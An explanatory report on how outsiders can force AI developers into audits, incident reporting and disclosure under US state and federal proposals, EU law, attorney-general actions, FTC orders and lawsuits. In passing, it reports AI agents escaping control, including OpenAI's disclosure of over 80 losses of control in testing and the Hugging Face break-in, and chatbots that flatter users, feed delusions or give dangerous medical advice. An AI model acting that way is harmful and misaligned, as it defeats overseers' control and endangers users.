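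Keeping state laws also has a practical advantage, because Illinois has enacted an audit requirement and Congress hasn't. A weak federal law that permanently overrides state laws could leave outsiders with less than they have today. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is stronger than the state laws on nearly every point except whistleblowers, so giving up the state laws for it could be worthwhile, as long as Congress doesn't weaken the audits while keeping the override.

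### What developers and critics want

OpenAI has pressed for one national standard. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, it asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Illinois adopted a similar provision in SB 315, which developers can satisfy by following federal rules that the state agency has found at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

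Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Both companies expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it that December, while calling for a federal law.

A year later, Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that evaluators would not need a license, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

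The biggest difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act is that the Act lets the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterward, while the draft requires the government to win in court first. A company has good reason to fear an official who can shut down its main product for weeks on a preliminary finding. But an imminent danger may cause harm before a judge can rule, and the evidence would mostly be in the company's own files. Dropping the evaluator license is harder to defend, because the developer could then hire an evaluator whose independence and methods no official had examined.

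Some critics think that even the existing laws go too far. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that SB 53 risks squeezing out startups and entrenching the biggest companies because it regulates how companies develop the technology. The revenue threshold removes much of this risk, because few startups take in $500 million a year. The risk is greater under the FRONTIER Act's large tier, where a company with little income could have to produce a framework, undergo a yearly audit and pay registration fees. Such a company would still have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it could probably afford to comply.

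In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They wrote that voluntary commitments, such as the White House pledge to hire auditors, "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The FRONTIER Act would meet their demand for audits and part of their demand for standards, but not their demand for state freedom.

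Other groups accept the narrower override. Rep. Lori Trahan reported that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that also signed the letter, backed the bill after the sponsors left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

The bill's clearest gap is its lack of protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that they would have no avenue for reporting a violation. According to the more exact account in *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill dropped a section of the June draft that would have protected whistleblowers across the industry. Employees could still use the bill's confidential channel for incident reports,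 which is open to any member of the public, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

State law protects employees better, though mainly a small group of them. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Illinois gives other staff some protection by extending its general whistleblower law to violations of SB 315. Neither act itself protects someone who takes documents to a reporter, which is how Meta's chatbot rules reached Reuters in 2025. The FRONTIER Act might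 leave these state protections in place, because its override of state law lists disclosures by developers and not by employees, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

### What an ordinary outsider gets

California and Illinois require a channel through which both developers and the public can report incidents, and New York took most of its amended wording from California. The FRONTIER Act would add a federal channel. In Illinois, the agency and the attorney general must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. An outsider also has to explain why an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually depends on facts inside the company.

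Outsiders can't read the incident reports that companies file in California and Illinois, because both states exempt them from public records laws. Illinois also exempts companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, unredacted audit reports and any auditors' notes that reach the state. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the IVO reports and supporting material that the government holds. Journalists who request these records under freedom of information laws will therefore get nothing, even if the records contain no trade secrets. The public will instead get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. If only two or three companies report in a year, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

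Outsiders also can't sue to enforce these laws. Under the California and Illinois acts, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, though the Illinois emergency management agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false yearly disclosure of its owners and contacts. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in sue for penalties, so federal inaction alone couldn't block enforcement. Its fines could also be much larger. A company that published its audit 90 days late would face up to $90 million, because each day would count as a separate violation. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit requirement covers.

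These measures give researchers little protection. A developer must publish a way for people to contact it, but it doesn't have to answer them, fix what they report or keep their accounts open. SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act contain no safe harbor for outside testers.

The largest gap in these laws concerns the harms people are most likely to encounter. A chatbot that told feverish users to double their painkiller dose would not trigger an incident report in California or Illinois, even if hundreds of people suffered liver damage, because each case would be a separate incident and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct that count as catastrophic. The laws also don't require reports of a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, discrimination, or most fraud. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a duty to report every harmful answer would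 overwhelm a small state office. But they could have required totals, such as the number of users a company knows its product has injured. People harmed in these ways have to rely on consumer-protection and injury law, which the state acts leave in place.

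## What can outsiders demand under European law?

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act lets officials demand a model's weights and keep a dangerous model off the European market. But most outsiders can't make officials use these powers. Two older laws, one on online platforms and one on personal data, give researchers and users some rights of their own.

### What the AI Act requires

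The Act has separate rules for models, such as GPT-5, and for the systems that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could harm health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold if they are similarly capable.

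artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the developers' duties, which have applied since August 2025. They must test each model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from hackers, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

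The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one person's death or serious injury. If a user damaged their liver after a chatbot told them to double a painkiller dose, and the developer learned of it, the developer might therefore have to report the injury in Europe, though not in California or Illinois.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign it. Those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the rest must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

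The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a new model for systemic risks. A developer can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, which generally means it scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities. A new flagship model that outperforms its predecessor should rarely qualify. A developer can also skip external testing if it finds no qualified evaluator after a real search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. This second exemption is easier to abuse, because the developer judges who is qualified.

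The Code also includes a version of the safe harbor that researchers have asked for. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to a version with few safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A researcher could apply for this access, but the protection covers only those the developer accepts.

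The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

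The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a serious breach. If OpenAI's staff first saw signs of it on 18 July, the company had until 23 July to tell the AI Office. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research or development before release, so OpenAI could argue that the reporting duty didn't cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI would find it harder to argue this about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month.

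Outsiders see little of the detailed reports that signatories give the AI Office on each model's risks. Signatories have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover anything officials obtain under Article 55.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

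The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these investigations, lets officials ask for source code, weights and everything an employee can reach. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch their tests. In an emergency, they can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case. To do so, they need only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

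The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or its rivals during at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence better than letting the developer choose, but it could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who have worked with developers under contract.

The AI Office prefers to begin with private talks. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year before its enforcement powers began. The office planned to continue or intensify these talks, and to use its formal powers where they were "not sufficient". Talks may well fix problems faster than a fine would, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether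 the office is pressing a company hard or has accepted its excuses.

The office may not have enough people to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A July 2026 amendment to the Act promises the office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

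### What the July 2026 amendments changed

That amendment was part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. It made the AI Office the only enforcer for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office is also the only enforcer for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

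For these systems, the AI Office can now enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and it must publish its decisions. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American developers do most of their work in the United States. The new powers also don't apply to the duties that cover models. Officials could search a developer's Dublin office over an illegal feature of its chatbot, but not over a failure to test whether its model helps with biological weapons. In that case they would have to request documents and access to the model.

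The amendments also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in regulated products. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

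This ban is unusually useful to outside testers. They can use a careful black-box test to show that a result is repeatable, and a flaw report to prove that the company knew about it. The company must correct misuse that it notices itself or that others report. Testers have to be careful with images of children, because the exception for testing depends on each country's criminal law.

### Getting the AI Office to act

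A researcher in Lyon who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous painkiller advice could try several routes under the Act. They differ mainly in what officials must do in response.

| Route | Who can use it | What officials must do | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | Take it into account | Investigate |
| Request from a national authority (Article 75) | National authorities | Say within four months whether they will act, and if not, why | Investigate |
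| Complaint about a model (Article 89) | Companies that build on the model | Hear the company before dropping a case that its complaint started | Open a case |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Inform the member states' AI board before using their powers | Use any of their powers over models |
| Whistleblower report (Article 87) | People who learn of a breach through work | Acknowledge it, follow up and reply, if they are national authorities | Investigate or penalize the company |

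The researcher would begin with Article 85. Since the same company makes the chatbot and its model, the complaint goes to the AI Office, not a French authority. The researcher must give a name, contact details, the country and an account of the breach, and gets a reference number. Under the law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* quotes it, complaints "shall be taken into account", which falls well short of a duty to investigate each one. The July amendments say only that the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint.

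The more serious obstacle is that the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model developers. So the researcher can't use it to argue that the developer failed to test its model properly. They could allege that the chatbot broke one of the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, but ordinary bad medical advice probably doesn't break any of them.

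Persuading a national authority to take up the case would help a researcher. If the authority has good reason to suspect a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. This is the only AI Act route that requires the AI Office to explain a refusal by a fixed date, though the office owes the explanation to the authority, not the researcher.

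Only a "downstream provider" (a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model) can formally complain that a model's developer has broken its duties. A pharmacy with a chatbot built on OpenAI's model could complain if it thought OpenAI had done so. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks complainants to show that they qualify and to give reasons and, where possible, evidence. The AI Office doesn't have to open a case, but if it opens one because of the complaint, it must let the pharmacy comment before closing the case without a penalty.

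The pharmacy might prefer not to complain, since few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must give their names, that the accused company can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after the case closes. A research group that released a small app built on the model might also qualify as a downstream provider, and would have less to lose. The Commission might treat the app as a pretext, but the Act doesn't obviously forbid this approach.

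The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model below the computing threshold should be classed as having systemic risk. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, which is 31 if all the seats are full. The researcher can send results to panel members but has no right to a reply. Even after an alert, under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" act but doesn't have to. Ignoring an alert would still be embarrassing, since the Commission itself appointed the experts.

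Employees have stronger rights. Article 87 applies the EU's general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. That law forbids employers from punishing staff for a report they reasonably believed to be true. An employer that fires someone who has made such a report must prove it had another reason. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. Unlike SB 53 and SB 315, the law also protects people who go to the press if officials failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

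Staff can also report directly to the AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use it. The feedback deadlines in the whistleblower law bind national authorities but not the Commission, so an employee who wants a guaranteed answer may do better to report to a national authority. The law protects whistleblowers through national employment laws, so an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but would probably struggle to use French or Irish law to get their job back.

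Since 27 July 2026, consumer groups that a member state has approved can also bring collective lawsuits against companies whose breaches of the AI Act harm consumers. Courts can order a company to stop the breach whether or not the AI Office has acted.

### Data and audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

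The designation could let researchers find out how often something happens across all of a chatbot's real conversations, which is the figure they most lack. Under Article 40, they can request unpublished data to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to public health and to children. They apply to a national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the request, it orders the company to provide the data.

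The researcher in Lyon could ask how many European users asked ChatGPT about painkillers in a given month, how many of them mentioned alcohol, and how many got the bad advice. OpenAI would have 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, such as counts instead of transcripts, and the regulator would decide. No route under the AI Act gives the researcher a regulator who can enforce the request.

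Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. A search engine finds information on the web, but many users never ask ChatGPT to search for anything. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. If the rules cover only answers that draw on web searches, OpenAI could refuse to share data on most conversations about self-harm or delusions.

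Large services have also resisted giving researchers data. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public posts, and fined it €120 million two years later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened another case in January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. X was already a designated platform, so the Commission could examine Grok as part of the platform.

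Designated services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Digital Services Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations. It can remove confidential passages from the published report but must send regulators the full version, whereas the Illinois law guarantees officials only the redacted version. OpenAI will probably have until early 2028 to complete its first audit, and the public may not see the report until that spring.

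### Complaints about personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no size threshold. A company whose companion chatbot had ten million European users and was built on a model below the AI Act's computing threshold would face neither yearly audits nor the duty to test for systemic risk. But users could still demand a copy of the personal data the company holds about them, which it would normally have to provide within a month. They can't demand anyone else's data, so a researcher would have to recruit many users and ask each to make a request.

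Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to a national authority or ask a nonprofit to do it for them. The authority must handle the complaint and tell the person about its progress or outcome within three months. If it doesn't, the person can take it to court, so the authority's duty to respond is much firmer than the AI Office's under Article 85. The Austrian nonprofit noyb filed such a complaint in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI didn't properly answer a request for the person's data and said it couldn't correct the date.

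A right to a response doesn't guarantee a result, as Italy's case against OpenAI shows. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, opened the case on its own initiative in March 2023, shortly after a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then let it return within about a month, after OpenAI had added an age check and a way for users to object to training on their data.

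The fine took much longer. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024) reported that OpenAI would appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026.

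PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that the company had obeyed the law. The GDPR normally gives a case about a company operating across the EU to the authority in the country where the company has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when the Garante began its investigation but had established one in Ireland by the time of the decision. The law allows exceptions, such as for urgent measures, but ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* reports that the court found that none applied.

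The Garante could still challenge the ruling on points of law before Italy's highest court. Otherwise, any penalty for the same conduct would have to come from Ireland, more than three years after the investigation began. The temporary block had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, because the company couldn't serve Italian users until it satisfied the regulator. While the fine was under appeal, OpenAI could keep operating as before.

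## Can regulators and lawsuits force a developer to accept oversight?

Every state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can already investigate and sue AI developers under general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws apply to everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, that the state laws on catastrophic risk leave out. They don't mention AI audits, though, so an attorney general who wants one has to get a court to order it or the company to agree to it.

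### The letter from 42 attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Character.AI's maker. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) links the letter to a series of deaths and psychiatric emergencies, including the suicides of teenagers in Florida and California.

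The attorneys general asked companies to let outside auditors, such as academics and civil-society groups, test models before release and publish their findings without company approval. Storyboard18 reports that the officials also wanted companies to handle mental-health incidents much as they handle security breaches, by logging them and notifying affected users. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) lists further requests, including recall procedures, warnings that stay on screen during a chat, and named executives responsible for the problem.

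The request about publication goes further than the Illinois audit law, under which the company hires the auditor and redacts the report. Under the request, a university team that found the painkiller flaw before launch could tell the public about it without the developer's consent.

The officials argued that some chatbots might already be breaking the law. They cited statutes that protect children online and, according to Inside Investigator, said that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide. The criminal argument is probably the weaker one, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and a company can show that it trained its chatbot to discourage such acts. Consumer-protection claims are easier to prove because a state can often win by showing that a company's safety claims were likely to mislead people, whatever the company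 intended.

The attorneys general gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, but the letter had no legal force. A company could accept some requests and refuse the rest, and it had no duty to publish its answer.

Six months later, the states moved from requests to a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and protection of children. OpenAI, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" to the subpoena. The timing probably helped the states, since a company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about serious legal risks.

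### Ten state lawsuits against OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character.AI early in 2026, in the first state case over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits, court-ordered changes and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled Floridians as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

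None of those remedies would necessarily bring in an outside checker, but on 28 September Florida added a request that would. Its motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. This would give an outsider a veto, which an audit does not. The court would still have to decide who the third party was, what standard it should apply and how much it could see. A judge in Highlands County, Florida, would also control work that OpenAI does mostly in California.

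Florida's lawyers built much of the motion on evidence that outsiders had already gathered. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that it cites the Hugging Face break-in and an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. Most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. The motion also quotes the reaction of Imran Ahmed, a researcher whose group tested ChatGPT's protections for minors using accounts registered for invented 13-year-olds: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." Ahmed's group had no power to compel OpenAI to act, but the state could present the group's findings to a judge.

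OpenAI responded that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida treated this as support for its request. The state's lawyers say in the motion that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the attorneys general filed separately because they hope to try the cases before local juries. Arizona's claims show how much general consumer law can cover. The state accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety and human oversight, hiding features that make users dependent, testing too little, and offering unlicensed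 and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting break-ins from consumers. The painkiller flaw would fall under the claim about medical advice.

The eight states want penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan doesn't list an auditor or a reporting system among the remedies. A judge who ordered safeguards would need a way to check them, so the order or a settlement could later include a monitor.

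### California's fight for information

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to end what the state calls a public nuisance, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

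A subpoena can produce little information. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered a subpoena in the state's investigation with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. A company that receives a subpoena can object, negotiate or send very little, and the state then has to ask a court to enforce it.

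During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI also said it learned of the loss of control in the Hugging Face case only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. This supports press reports about when OpenAI found out. Without a list of the 80-plus incidents, which Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide, it is hard to tell how serious they were. They could include harmless escapes that staff stopped in seconds.

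OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and had strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Both sides have a point. The public learned a lot from Wijk and colleagues' investigation, but OpenAI set the terms, whereas in a lawsuit a judge decides what the company can leave out.

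### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta had already used a different power over OpenAI, the authority of state attorneys general to supervise charities' assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so when it wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money more easily, it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for concessions.

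OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. On safety questions, directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests. Delaware also secured advance notice of major governance changes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

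These powers are stronger than those of most outside auditors, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, so the states made internal oversight binding without adding an outside body. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project later asked Bonta to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and record of keeping its promises were good enough for it to provide independent oversight. Bonta sued OpenAI 13 months after announcing that it would put safety first, alleging that the company had prioritized growth instead.

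The states could obtain these conditions without a trial because OpenAI needed something from them. They have no similar leverage over a developer that has always been an ordinary company.

### How a settlement can impose an assessor

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can order companies to provide information for a study of their industry. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. The companies have to answer, but their answers are confidential and the agency may take years to publish anything. It ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information in December 2020 and released its report in September 2024.

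A civil investigative demand is similar to a subpoena and can lead to a case against the company that receives it. Zweifel-Keegan cites an Axios report that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards.

If the FTC decides that a company has deceived people, it often settles the case with a consent order, in which the company accepts a set of duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The main consumer-protection statute doesn't require an outside assessor, but a company can agree to one. FTC orders commonly last 20 years. The agency can seek fines if a company breaks an order, but generally can't for a first deceptive act.

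Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011, after the FTC accused it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. The final order, issued in 2012, required an outside professional to assess Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments, and in the one covering February 2015 to February 2017, it found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

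In December 2015, Facebook learned from a newspaper report that a researcher's app had collected users' data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Most of the public heard about it in March 2018, from journalists and a whistleblower.

The assessments were weak partly because PwC tested controls that Facebook had described and relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said. An assessor who works this way can confirm that every app developer agreed not to sell data but never find out whether any of them sold it.

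In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order and accepted a stricter one. The outside assessor now has to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and can't rely primarily on managers' statements. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook also has 30 days from discovery to report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. These terms amount to an audit and incident-reporting system, created without a new law from Congress.

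A similar order for a chatbot company could require an assessor to randomly sample real conversations every quarter, count the dangerous medical answers and report the rate to the agency. This would give the agency a figure that outside testers can't measure, though the public might not see it.

Pieces Technologies, a small AI company, sold Texas hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a five-year settlement in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain how it calculated them or hire an independent auditor to check its products' performance. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the original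 claim.

### What private lawsuits can uncover

People who have been harmed can also sue, and their lawyers can then use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company will normally first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and may avoid most discovery if the judge agrees.

The largest known court-ordered disclosure by an AI developer comes from the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the full sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all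 the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that its users expected privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

Researchers could use a sample that size to answer many safety questions too. If ChatGPT gave a certain kind of dangerous advice in one conversation per million, the sample should contain about 20 examples. If it contained none, the true rate would probably be below one in 6.7 million. But the publishers' lawyers and experts got the logs for a copyright case, and the court's confidentiality rules stop them from using the logs to study medical advice.

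Discovery matters even more to victims who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Videos he had posted showed ChatGPT encouraging his belief that people were plotting against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December and said the company had declined to provide the full history of his chats. The estate had no right to open Soelberg's account, but in discovery its lawyers can ask for the missing conversations, any automatic warnings they triggered, and the company's pre-release tests of the model.

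A developer can also demand information from the people suing it. In the suit brought by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI's lawyers asked for a list of people who attended the teenager's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. OpenAI may have wanted witnesses to Raine's state of mind, which is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death, but such requests could deter other families from suing.

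### Keeping the evidence private

Most of what a company hands over never becomes public. Judges commonly issue protective orders that limit who can read confidential documents, sometimes to only the other side's lawyers and experts. These orders make companies more willing to produce sensitive material, and they protect chatbot users who have no part in the case. But they can also prevent a lawyer who learns of a continuing danger from warning anyone outside the case.

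The public is more likely to see documents that the parties use in court. A judge usually needs a good reason to seal evidence that affects a decision, and trials are mostly open. In January 2026, for example, a court unsealed evidence from Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, including private notes by Greg Brockman, the company's president.

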